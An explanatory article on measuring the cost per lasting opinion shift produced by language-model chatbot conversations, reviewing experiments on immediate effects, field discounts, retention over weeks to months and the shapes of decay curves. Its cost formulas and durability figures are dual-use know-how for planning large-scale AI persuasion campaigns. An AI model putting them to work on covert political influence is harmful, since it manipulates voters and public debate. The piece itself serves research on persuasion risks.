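# Measuring what it costs to change opinions lastingly with language models

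## What is the cost of a lasting opinion shift, and how is it calculated?

The cost of a lasting opinion shift is the money a campaign must spend to have one more person hold a given position at a stated date than would have held it without the campaign. That extra person is a *net persuaded person*, and the date is the *horizon*, which might be five weeks or ten months after the persuasive conversation. Political scientists have calculated similar costs for doorstep visits, leaflets and newspaper articles for more than twenty years. The question now also applies to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), which can hold a persuasive conversation with anyone willing to type back, for a few cents of computing each time.

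*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts something as persuasion only if it deliberately tries to move what people think or do towards a chosen position. Most research on persuasion by language models does not report what it costs. A typical study measures how far opinions have moved a few minutes after one message or conversation. This is worth measuring, but it leaves out the cost of getting people into the conversation and what happens to their opinions over the following weeks.

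### How a persuasion experiment works

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran a standard persuasion experiment. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group watched a video that had nothing to do with immigration. Another watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he thinks undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at public colleges. The other two groups chatted by text with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. The chatbot presented itself as a human to one of these groups and as an AI to the other, which made no detectable difference. The chats were short, with the median participant taking four turns and typing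 about a hundred words. Then everyone rated three statements about immigrants and college costs on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbot. People who would choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot presumably differ from people who wouldn't, so comparing them would mix up the effect of the conversation with whatever made them choose it. Randomly assigned groups start out alike on average, so any later gap comes from the treatment or from chance. The researchers use the *control group*, which watched the irrelevant video, to estimate what everyone else would have thought without the persuasion. A simple before-and-after comparison can't provide that estimate, because opinions drift, the news changes, and people sometimes answer a question differently the second time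 just because they have had a few minutes to think about it.

The *immediate effect* is the average answer in the treated group minus the average answer in the control group, measured right after the treatment. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, used this difference to make the results of all the trials they knew of comparable. Researchers usually ask for people's opinions before the treatment too. They don't have to, since randomisation already makes the groups comparable, but adjusting for each person's starting opinion removes a lot of noise and so gives a more precise estimate from the same number of participants.

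In the immigration experiment, the people who had talked to the chatbot ended up 0.363 points higher on the five-point scale than the control group. The teacher's video did about as well, at 0.349. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model by now. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, have since found seven newer ones more persuasive than campaign advertisements.)

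The figure of 0.363 doesn't measure what it would cost to shift opinions in a real electorate, because the researchers paid everyone to take part. Nobody had to notice an advertisement, click on it, and decide to spend five minutes arguing with a language model about tuition fees.

### Receiving and accepting

In political science, a standard account of opinion change has two steps. A person first receives a political message, and then accepts or rejects it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, summarised earlier research this way, and his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, developed the idea into the Receive-Accept-Sample model. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, credited older studies with the two-step idea, withdrew a fair amount of the book's surrounding argument, and maintained that the core model still works well when properly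 applied.

Chen and colleagues applied the model to chatbots and criticized the existing literature for studying acceptance almost exclusively. Chatbots are at a disadvantage in the receiving step because people must choose to talk to them, whereas viewers only have to stay in front of the television to see an advertisement.

The two steps also interact, which matters when multiplying them together. In the lecture slides *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, Magazinnik (2020) quotes the book's assumptions. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it, and people resist arguments that clash with their leanings only insofar as they know enough to notice the clash. Together, these assumptions imply that the people easiest to reach with a political message tend to be the best equipped to resist it, while many who might be persuaded more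 easily don't hear it. An effect measured in one group therefore doesn't automatically apply to a group recruited differently. In Chen and colleagues' transcripts, for example, paid Prolific participants looked more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta advertisements.

The "sample" part of the model predicts how opinions change after a conversation. It holds that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind when asked, rather than by reporting a fixed opinion, and that recent considerations come to mind most easily. A survey taken minutes after a conversation therefore measures opinions when the chatbot's arguments are easiest to recall. Some of the effect should fade by a later survey, even if every participant answers sincerely both times.

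### Scale points are not people

Suppose a study finds that a conversation moved opinion by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as support. It is very tempting to read this as "10% of people changed sides". That doesn't follow. Here are some invented populations that all show an average move of 10 points:

- Everybody starts at 20 and ends at 30. Nobody has changed sides.
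- Everybody starts at 45 and ends at 55. The whole population has changed sides.
- One person in ten goes from 0 to 100, and the rest don't budge. Here, and only here, 10% have changed sides.

Researchers can't tell from an average shift in scale points how many people were persuaded on net, and the number could be zero. To count people, they have to choose a cut-off on the scale and compare the shares of the treated and control groups above it. Chen and colleagues also did this, counting any degree of agreement as support and grouping indifference with opposition. By that measure, support for in-state tuition was about 13 percentage points higher right after the chatbot conversation and about 5 points higher five weeks later.

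The coding counts a participant who moved from neutral to mild agreement as one persuaded person, but it doesn't count a participant who moved from strong opposition to neutral, which is arguably the more impressive change. The figure is also a net one, so thirteen points could mean that 13 people in a hundred were persuaded and nobody moved away, or that 20 were persuaded and 7 moved away. Comparing group averages can't distinguish these cases.

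The choice of measure changes how durable the effect looks. On the five-point scale, 0.206 of the original 0.363 points remained after five weeks, or 57%. In the share of people supporting in-state tuition, roughly 5 of 13 percentage points remained, or 38%. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, because the scale score averages three statements and the share concerns only one of them. Anyone calculating a cost should at least take the immediate effect and the remaining effect from the same measure. Applying the 57% to the 13 percentage points would give a lasting shift of more than 7 points, when the researchers found about 5.

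The cost of changing an opinion can also be mistaken for the cost of changing a vote. Chen and colleagues sometimes write of the cost per "vote", but their participants were answering questions about policy. A net persuaded person is someone whose opinion changed, and whether their vote changes too has to be measured separately. Zaller points to work by Gabriel Lenz showing that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions on issues but then give those positions little weight when choosing whom to vote for.

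### The formula

With the outcome in people rather than scale points, the calculation is one division:

**cost per lasting shift = total spending ÷ (people invited × take-up × immediate effect × field discount × retention at the horizon)**

*Total spending* should cover everything the campaign pays for: advertising, staff, any gift cards for participants, and the inference cost of running the model for the conversations. *People invited* is everyone who gets the chance to take part, such as everyone who sees the advertisement. *Take-up* is the share of them who actually have the conversation. Multiplying these two gives the number of conversations, which depends on what counts as one. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chat with a $1 reward, 102 people typed at least one statement to the chatbot and only 73 typed two, so requiring two statements instead of one cuts take-up by more than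 a quarter.

The *immediate effect* is expressed as the share of people who change sides, so 13 percentage points becomes 0.13. The *field discount* is the fraction of this effect that would occur outside a survey, among people who haven't been paid or told to pay attention. *Retention* is the fraction of the immediate effect that remains at the horizon.

The field discount is probably the term that researchers know least about. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of the teacher video's effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so the experts' disagreement alone could change the estimated cost sixtyfold. It's also unclear how well guesses about video advertisements apply to chatbots. Someone who chose to start a conversation is presumably paying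 more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to finish, but can also close the window at any moment. Chen and colleagues applied no discount to the chatbot in their own estimates, and acknowledged that this might make it look more cost-effective than it is.

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them doubles the cost. If an evaluator knows take-up, field discount and retention each only to within a factor of two, the estimated cost could be off by a factor of eight in either direction, before any statistical error in the measured effect.

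The opposite mistake is to count a term twice. Suppose researchers skip the survey panel, randomly choose which households to invite, and poll all the households five weeks later, including those that ignored the invitation. The difference between invited and uninvited households is an *intent-to-treat effect*, the average effect on everyone assigned to be reached. It already reflects take-up, real-world inattention and five weeks of fading. The cost per lasting shift is therefore spending divided by the product of the number of people invited and that effect. Multiplying the effect by take-up again would count the non-responders twice and overstate the cost.

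### A worked example, and the cost of the next shift

All the numbers in this example are invented. A campaign spends $4,000 on an advertisement that reaches 100,000 people, and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. The immediate effect is 13 percentage points, so the 1,000 conversations produce 130 shifts at $31 each. At the horizon, 40% of the effect remains, leaving 52 lasting shifts at $77 each. If the real-world effect is half of what the survey experiment found, there are 26 lasting shifts at $154 each, five times the initial $31.

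The campaign then spends another $4,000 to reach 100,000 more people. Only 0.7% of them have a conversation, because the people most willing to talk have already come forward.

| | First $4,000 | Second $4,000 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 700 | 1,700 |
| Immediate shifts | 130 | 91 | 221 |
| Cost per immediate shift | $31 | $44 | $36 |
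| Lasting shifts (40% retention) | 52 | 36.4 | 88.4 |
| Cost per lasting shift | $77 | $110 | $90 |
| Cost per lasting shift with a field discount of one half | $154 | $220 | $181 |

The *average cost* is total spending divided by all the lasting shifts: $8,000 over 88.4, or $90 before the field discount. The *marginal cost* is the extra spending divided by the extra lasting shifts: $4,000 over 36.4, or $110. If the campaign could get lasting shifts some other way for $100 each, its average cost would be lower than the alternative, but the extra shifts from the latest round would have cost more. An evaluator judging whether an operation could grow tenfold should look at the marginal cost, but a small pilot study provides very little information about it.

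(Marginal cost can also sit *below* the average. If half of the first $4,000 had gone on building the chatbot, a one-off expense, the next round would buy twice as much advertising for the same money, and the average would fall for a while before scarcity of willing talkers pushed it back up.)

### Counting months instead of people

A cost per lasting shift depends on a single date. That's a strength if the date matters and a nuisance if it doesn't.

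In the first $4,000 example, without the field discount, 130 people changed sides on the day, and 52 of them remained changed after one month. At least two patterns fit these figures. In one, the number falls steadily during the month and then stays at 52. In the other, it keeps falling at the same rate, so that 40% of the remaining shifts survive each further month. Both patterns give a cost of $77 per lasting shift at one month. At three months, the first still leaves 52 people, at $77 each, while the second leaves about 8, at roughly $480 each.

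A *person-month* of changed opinion is one person holding the advocated position for one month longer than they otherwise would have. To count person-months, plot the number of net persuaded people against time and take the area under the curve:

**person-months = ∫ n(t) dt, from the day of the conversation to the end of the period of interest**

where n(t) is the number of net persuaded people t months after the conversation. Over six months, the campaign whose effect levels off earns 91 person-months in the first month (the average of 130 and 52) and 52 in each of the next five, for a total of 351. The leaky campaign earns about 141. Their prices are $11 and $28 per person-month, a gap that the one-month headcount completely hides.

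For an election, the better unit is the number of people still persuaded on election day. The horizon should be the time between the conversation and the vote, and person-months accumulated before then have no value by themselves. Person-months suit a continuing policy debate, because legislators look at polls all year and a view that thousands of people hold for three months may influence them even if it's gone by the fourth. To calculate person-months, researchers have to survey people at several dates to measure how the effect changes over time. The unit also treats twelve people persuaded for a month as worth the same as one person persuaded for a year, a judgement that not everybody will share.

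### Cost per vote and cost per mind

This arithmetic predates chatbots. Green and Gerber (2019), in the *Introduction* to *Get Out the Vote*, a handbook on turnout campaigns, judge every tactic by how many votes it produces per dollar. The experiments behind the book randomly pick people from a list of potential voters to receive a visit, a letter or a phone call, then check public records to see who voted. Because the experiments measure actual voting on election day, the researchers need neither a field discount nor a retention rate.

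The price per vote varies a lot by tactic. Roll Call (2004), a Washington newspaper, reported Green's figure of about $19 for door-to-door canvassing and as much as $200 for direct mail and some kinds of phone bank. The World (2016), a radio programme, quoted $31 for canvassing and $91 to $137 for mail, from Green and his colleague. The price also depends on the election. VoteAmerica's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-examined 240 of the field experiments and reports that effects shrink in prominent elections, where voters are already paying attention and other campaigns are also canvassing them. A price measured in a low-profile local primary therefore won't hold in a presidential race.

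Green and Gerber also describe a trade-off in which more personal contact works better but is harder to repeat on a large scale. Chatbot conversations might ease that trade-off. Still, turnout is an easier target than opinion in one respect, because a turnout campaign mostly needs to get people who already agree with it to vote.

The closest precursor to the formula above comes from a study of persuasion itself, *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to read either one of five published opinion pieces or none. The pieces had a libertarian slant and covered subjects such as a flat tax and the Amtrak railway. The researchers ran nearly the same experiment on 2,181 journalists, congressional staffers and other policy professionals.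 Among the online workers, the pieces moved opinion on their own subjects by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale.

To count minds changed, the researchers needed a yes-or-no outcome, but they hadn't asked a yes-or-no question. They therefore combined each subject's answers into one score and set the cutoff for agreement at the control group's median, so exactly half of that group "agrees" with the author by definition. By this measure, reading a piece raised agreement by 20 percentage points among the online workers and 12 among the professionals. With the cutoff at the 25th percentile instead, the increases fall to 13 and 6 points, which doubles the cost per mind changed for the professionals. The researchers disclose this and acknowledge that they didn't fix the cutoff in advance.

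Coppock and colleagues divide the cost of an op-ed by its readership times the percentage-point change in agreement. Under optimistic assumptions, an op-ed costs $5,000 to write and place, reaches 400,000 readers and changes the minds of 20% of them, for about 6 cents per mind changed. Under cautious assumptions, it costs $50,000, reaches 200,000 readers and changes the minds of 10%, for $2.50 per mind changed. They consider anything from 50 cents to $3 reasonable.

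Those prices are for immediate shifts. The same study followed the online workers for a month and found that about half of the effect had gone by day 10, with little further loss by day 30. Including that retention in the equation doubles the range to between about 12 cents and $5. This range still doesn't include a discount for weaker effects in the field. The researchers accept that their estimates may be an upper bound on the real-world effect, because newspaper readers skip pieces that look dull or disagreeable. An arbitrary discount of one half would double the price again, to between 25 cents and $10. The readership figure is also uncertain, because it depends on a guess that at most a quarter of the people who open the opinion pages read any given piece.

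Even at $10 per changed mind, an op-ed looks much cheaper than a vote at $31. This is partly because the newspaper has already paid to gather its 400,000 readers. At the $5,000 end, the money buys a ghost-writer and a placement, whereas a chatbot campaign has to find its own audience. However, the researchers estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches only about 0.2% of American adults, so if a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. Further op-eds in the same newspaper would mostly reach the same people.

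## How quickly do the effects of AI conversations fade?

In experiments on political and social questions, between 36% and 60% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after three to five weeks. In the one study that measured effects after five to ten months, about 14% remained. A lasting shift costs two and a half times as much as an immediate one if 40% of the effect remains, and about seven times as much if 14% remains.

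To measure retention, researchers later ask the same participants the same questions and compare the treated and control groups again. They need to retest the control group too, because people who never had the conversation also change their answers. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The researchers asked 375 people to rate the truth of 16 popular myths about psychology from 0 to 100, and picked out the one each person believed most firmly (for instance, that we use only 10% of our brains). One group then discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. Another read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and a control group chatted with the model about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

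Among the people who completed every survey, average belief right after the conversation was 52 in the AI group and 85 in the control group. Two months later it was 57 and 75. The AI group had kept nearly 90% of its change relative to its own starting point of 91, but only 55% relative to the control group, because the gap between the groups had narrowed from 33 points to 18. Two thirds of that narrowing came from the control group, whose average belief fell ten points even though nobody had argued against it. Part of that drop is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected each person's most extreme rating, and extreme ratings tend to be followed by milder ones.

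### After three to five weeks

Chen and colleagues ran their immigration experiment just before Christmas 2024 and surveyed the participants again in late January, when 3,412 of the original 5,198 answered. As noted earlier, 57% of the chatbot's effect on the five-point scale remained. The 38% retention for the share of people supporting in-state tuition was calculated from the approximate figures in their main text, where the effect fell from 13 to 5 percentage points. In the detailed results in their appendix, it fell from 15.5 to 6.9 points, a retention of 45%. Dividing the cost by 5 instead of 6.9 makes a lasting shift look almost 40% more expensive than it was.

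In the appendix, the researchers also counted supporters on the scale's other two questions, about government help with college costs and equal benefits. On these, 37% and 45% of the effect remained, so all three headcounts faded faster than the scale built from the same questions. This makes it less likely that the scale faded more slowly than the tuition headcount only because it averages three questions. Perhaps many people who had just crossed from neutral into mild agreement slipped back, while people who had softened from strong to mild opposition stayed there. The difference could also be due to chance. Based on the standard errors, a rough 95% range for retention is 37% to 76% on the scale and 23% to 66% for the tuition headcount.

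British participants kept somewhat less of the effect. In the first of the three experiments in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people held two conversations about policy, and the researchers surveyed them again a month later. Among those who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% of the first conversation's effect remained and 42% of the second's. The first conversations covered ten issues and the second drew on nearly 700, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of topic. The researchers calculated both the immediate and the later effect from people who answered both times, so these ratios are cleaner than Chen and colleagues', whose immediate figure includes everyone who later dropped out.

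A third estimate comes from a side test within a longer field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or weighed its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. The later effect was clearly above zero, but the 60% figure is very imprecise, because the standard errors are consistent with retention below 10% or with no fading at all.

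### After five to ten months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. Participants discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI model or a human. The humans ranged from ordinary crowd workers to champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers invited everyone back in September 2026, and 2,782 people, about two thirds of those who had discussed policy, rated the same statements again. This was ten months after the conversation for most of them, and five months after for participants in the last of the three policy experiments.

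After ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The 95% interval around the 1.9 runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the share of the AI models' effect that remained could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. A shift that lasts ten months would therefore be between four and thirty-two times as expensive as an immediate one. If the number of people persuaded fades faster than the average score, as it did in the immigration experiment, the share of them who stay persuaded is below the 14% estimated from average scores.

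The researchers had thought about a reason for AI effects to fade faster than human ones. AI models write long messages almost instantly, which leaves people less time to think of counterarguments, and earlier research suggests that opinions formed with less thought don't last as long. They didn't find this. The AI models kept 14% of their effect and the humans 5%, though the human figure is too imprecise to say that the rates really differ. (The follow-up wasn't part of the researchers' preregistered plan, but they analysed it with the statistical models that they had registered for the main experiments.)

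In a separate experiment in the same paper, participants talked to an AI model or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the fundraisers' group, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more. The gap had been nearly 15 pence in the first round, so at most about a third of it remained.

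### Cases with little fading

Some researchers have found no fading, mostly in follow-ups after two weeks. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to raise intellectual humility, meaning people's recognition that their beliefs might be wrong. Half of their 400 participants worked through the idea with a language model, applied it to examples and made up examples of their own. The rest had an unrelated conversation of the same length. The effect was 0.187 points on a seven-point scale both right afterwards and two weeks later. However, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.09, so the true effect could have halved without the experiment reliably showing it.

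Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and had a chatbot argue for leniency on some acts that a participant had judged harshly. Average ratings of those acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 at the two-week follow-up, which 47 people completed. The researchers describe this as a growing effect, but ratings of the control acts, which participants hadn't debated, fell too. With that drift subtracted, the effect was 0.47 points on both dates. The chatbot also argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and regression to the mean would move ratings in the same directions. The researchers report extra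 checks that exclude this explanation, but with so few participants, a larger replication would be more convincing.

In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 554 people in Britain in which one effect shrank and another grew. In the most effective version, a language model took participants through a role-play in which they had to flee their home. Their willingness to support refugees was 7.7 points higher than the control group's right afterwards and 5.9 points higher after two weeks. The difference in support for refugee-friendly policies grew from 7.6 to 9.6 points over the same period. Neither two-week effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the 126% retention for policy support mostly reflects how noisy these ratios are.

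In a better-known 2024 study with a longer follow-up, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a language model argue with more than two thousand people about a conspiracy theory each believed. Corbett and Tangen report that belief fell by about 20% on average and that the effect persisted two months later. A 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* concerned the American presidential election. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. They call such effects durable, which could mean that 30% of the change remained or all of it.

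The table lists the follow-ups with a measurable retention rate, ordered by how long after the conversation they took place. Effects are differences from a control group, except in two studies. The social media test compared a favourable chatbot with a balanced one, and the study of moral judgements compared acts that participants had debated with acts they hadn't.

| Study | What it measured | Interval | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
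|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett and Tangen | Belief in a psychology myth (0–100) | 10 days | 36.6 | 29.1 | 80% |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility (1–7) | 14 days | 0.187 | 0.187 | 100% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | Willingness to support refugees (0–100) | 2 weeks | 7.7 | 5.9 | 77% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | Support for refugee policies (0–100) | 2 weeks | 7.6 | 9.6 | 126% |
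| Teng and colleagues | Leniency of moral judgements (1–9) | 14–16 days | 0.47 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media (standard deviations) | 3 weeks | 0.168 | 0.101 | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British policy opinions (0–100) | 1 month | – | – | 36% and 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration scale (1–5) | 5 weeks | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Share supporting in-state tuition (percentage points) | 5 weeks | 15.5 | 6.9 | 45% |
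| Corbett and Tangen | Belief in a psychology myth (0–100) | 2 months | 36.6 | 20.0 | 55% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | British policy opinions (0–100) | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), humans | British policy opinions (0–100) | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

Some effects hold up much better than others partly because they were measured after two weeks rather than five. Beliefs about facts may also last longer than policy preferences, although two studies count against this explanation. Someone who learns that brain scans show activity all over the brain has a specific reason to reject the myth that we use only 10% of it, and that reason will still hold months later. A preference about tuition fees depends on weighing fairness against cost, and people can return to their earlier view without learning anything new. But Corbett and Tangen's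 study dealt with factual myths, and nearly half of the AI's advantage had gone after two months. The models in the ten-month study also relied on facts, making dozens of checkable claims per conversation, and most of their effect disappeared.

Competing messages may matter more. Hardly anyone campaigns against intellectual humility, so little in an ordinary fortnight pushes people back toward their old views. On immigration, by contrast, Donald Trump took office and signed a batch of orders two days before Chen and colleagues' follow-up began. The control group lived through the same news, so the comparison is still fair, but a five-minute chat from December had to compete with a lot of it. Salience (how prominent an issue is in people's minds) could work in either direction, since people also tend to hold firmer views on prominent issues, which makes them harder to move in the first place.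 None of these researchers randomly varied the amount of competing news or compared the fading of factual and political beliefs within one experiment, so these explanations remain guesses.

### The shape of the curve

An evaluator who knows that 40% of an effect remains after one month would greatly underestimate what remains after ten by assuming exponential decay, in which the same fraction remains after each further month. That assumption leaves 0.4 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.01% of the original effect. The ten-month study found about 14%, more than a thousand times as much. Participants in that study returned after different intervals, but even if all of them had returned after only five months, exponential decay would have left 1%, which is below the study's range of 3% to 26%.

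Two other curves pass through both points. Write R(t) for the share of the immediate effect that remains after t months:

- **Exponential:** R(t) = 0.4^t. The proportional loss is the same every month.
- **Power law:** R(t) = 0.4 × t^(−0.456). Each doubling of the time since the conversation removes the same proportion, about 27%, so the loss keeps slowing down but never stops. (The formula breaks down in the first few days, where it gives more than 100%.)
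- **Permanent remainder:** R(t) = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.302^t. Most of the effect decays exponentially, and 14% of it never goes away.

| Months since the conversation | Exponential | Power law | Permanent remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 29% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | almost 0 | 9% | 14% |

The fit of the second and third curves isn't evidence for either, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points like these. The two points also come from different studies. The 40% is a round figure for GPT-4o in the winter of 2024–25, while the 14% comes from mostly newer models, other issues and longer conversations. The effects of the newer conversations may have faded exponentially but slowly, with 82% remaining after the first month and the same proportion kept each month after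 that. That would be about twice the 40% measured after one month in the earlier study. This is possible, but nobody surveyed the participants in the newer conversations after one month to check.

Studies with several follow-ups of the same people avoid this problem. In the newspaper op-ed experiment by Coppock and colleagues, described in the previous section, about half of the effect had faded by day 10. Had it kept halving every ten days, an eighth would have remained on day 30, but the researchers found little further loss. Corbett and Tangen's results on myths also suggest that the loss slows over time. The AI's advantage fell by 20% in the first ten days. Had it kept losing 20% of what remained every ten days, a quarter would have been left after two months, but 55% was. This evidence is weaker, because the ten-day estimate has a wide margin of error and a slower, steady rate of loss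 would also fit.

We would expect the loss to slow down if some people retain the effect better than others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that three quarters of the immediate effect comes from people who barely took in the argument and keep only 20% of their shift from one month to the next. The other quarter comes from people who properly changed their minds and keep 94%. The effect fades exponentially in each group, but the combined loss slows because after a while nearly everyone who was going to forget has forgotten. Together the groups retain 39% of the effect after one month and 13% after ten, close to the real figures. The remainder keeps fading and is down to 6% after two years. At that point the power law gives 9% and the curve with a permanent remainder gives 14%, so estimates beyond the last survey depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

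The choice of curve also affects the person-months described earlier. Over ten months, each immediate shift yields about 1.1 person-months of changed opinion under the exponential curve, 2.1 with a permanent remainder and 2.5 under the power law. An evaluator who assumes the early rate of loss continues would therefore overestimate the cost per person-month roughly twofold, and the cost per person still persuaded at ten months by a factor of more than a thousand. Without a survey near the date of interest, using the range from a study with a similar interval is safer than extending any curve.

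### Videos, advertisements and doorstep conversations

In the immigration experiment, the effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video faded at about the same rate. After five weeks, 56% of the video's effect remained (0.196 points), compared with 57% of the chatbot's. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, 44% of the textbook passage's effect and 55% of the AI conversation's remained after two months. Op-eds kept about half of their effect over one month. In all of these survey experiments, researchers paid people to read, watch or chat, and roughly half of the effect remained after a month or two.

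The effects of television advertising seem to fade faster. In a 2011 study, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where a Texas governor's campaign advertisements ran, and found a large but very short-lived effect on voters' preferences. Seth Hill and colleagues similarly found in 2013, from surveys taken throughout American campaigns, that most of the effect of advertising decayed quickly, though some of it lasted for weeks in a presidential race. The effects may fade quickly because a real campaign is full of opposing advertisements. If so, survey experiments will tend to overstate how long a chatbot's effect would last during an election.

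Deep canvassing gives persuaders some hope of lasting effects. A canvasser asks people on their doorsteps about their own experiences and listens at length before making any argument. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in 2016 on attitudes towards transgender people and could still detect the effect months later, by which time participants had also seen opposing arguments. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions largely on training materials for such conversations, telling it to listen, show compassion and make itself vulnerable, but its effect faded just as fast as the video's. The comparison is loose because the issues and the people were different, but it gives no sign that a language model can make its effects last as long by copying a canvasser's manner. The effects of doorstep conversations might last because another person is present, or because somebody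 took the trouble to come.

### Who comes back for the follow-up

Every retention figure is based only on the people who answered the second survey. In the immigration experiment, about a third of the participants didn't, and those who did were two or three years older on average and more often white. This limits how far the result applies to everyone else. Dropout would be a more serious problem if different kinds of people had left the treated and control groups, because the groups would no longer be comparable.

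Chen and colleagues lost 32% of their control group and about 35% of the people who had talked to the chatbot to dropout. In the worst case, all the extra people who returned in the control group opposed in-state tuition, which would have lowered that group's support and made the chatbot look more effective than it was. Removing them would cut the five-week effect by less than 4 points, from 6.9 to no less than about 3. Dropout of this size could therefore change the retention rate a good deal, but it couldn't plausibly have created the whole lasting effect. The returning groups also had similar starting opinions on immigration and other subjects.

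Corbett and Tangen's experiment looks more vulnerable to bias from dropouts. By the two-month survey they had lost 20% of the control group, but only 11% of the AI group and 8% of the textbook readers. They found that the people who left had started with about the same strength of belief as those who stayed. That's reassuring, although it doesn't show whether the leavers in the control group resembled the leavers in the AI group. In the ten-month study, return rates were about the same for people who had talked to AI models and to humans. The researchers also weighted the returners to resemble the original sample and ran a worst-case calculation, and the AI models still had a lead over humans in both analyses.

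As another precaution, the retention calculation uses a 12.9-point immediate effect measured only in conversations whose participants later returned. If the easily persuaded are also the most willing to answer another survey, dividing the returners' later effect by everyone's immediate effect will make persuasion look more durable than it is. Other studies could take the same precaution at no cost.

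### Do participants just want to please the researcher?

Participants in a persuasion experiment can often guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for a policy may report agreement out of politeness or to finish sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain this way. To stay polite ten months later, a participant would have to remember which side the other party had taken on which issue, and many had discussed several issues. The researchers also never told participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so a wish to please can't easily explain why AI models still led humans by 1.5 points.

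However, the argument covers only the effect that lasted. If some participants agreed out of politeness on the day and gave their honest opinion in September, their politeness would be part of the 86% that disappeared. Fading and pretence look the same in these data, so it is hard to tell how persuasive the conversation really was. This matters less for estimating the cost of a lasting shift, because the later effect already excludes most of the politeness.

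People may also try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Bashardoust and colleagues point out that asking the same questions before and after a conversation can prime people or anchor them to their first answer. A participant who remembers ticking "agree" last time may tick it again without having thought about refugees since, and the researchers would record a lasting change of mind. To reduce this risk, they didn't ask for opinions before the conversation in their two-week study. This made their estimates less precise, because they could no longer adjust for each person's starting point, and it is partly why their two-week effects were too uncertain to count as significant. Their participants still answered once right after the conversation, so they had an earlier answer to remember. To remove the problem completely, researchers would have to ask a random group of participants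 for their opinion only at the later date.

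## Do larger and newer models persuade more for the money?

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive than smaller ones, but their higher running costs nearly cancel out the gain. On plausible figures, a tenfold larger model lowers the cost of each point of opinion change by about 3%, though the evidence is also consistent with a small increase. Even so, newer models have overtaken campaign videos and expert human persuaders. Size probably explains only part of that, because post-training and the instructions a model receives have often made a bigger difference.

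### Single messages

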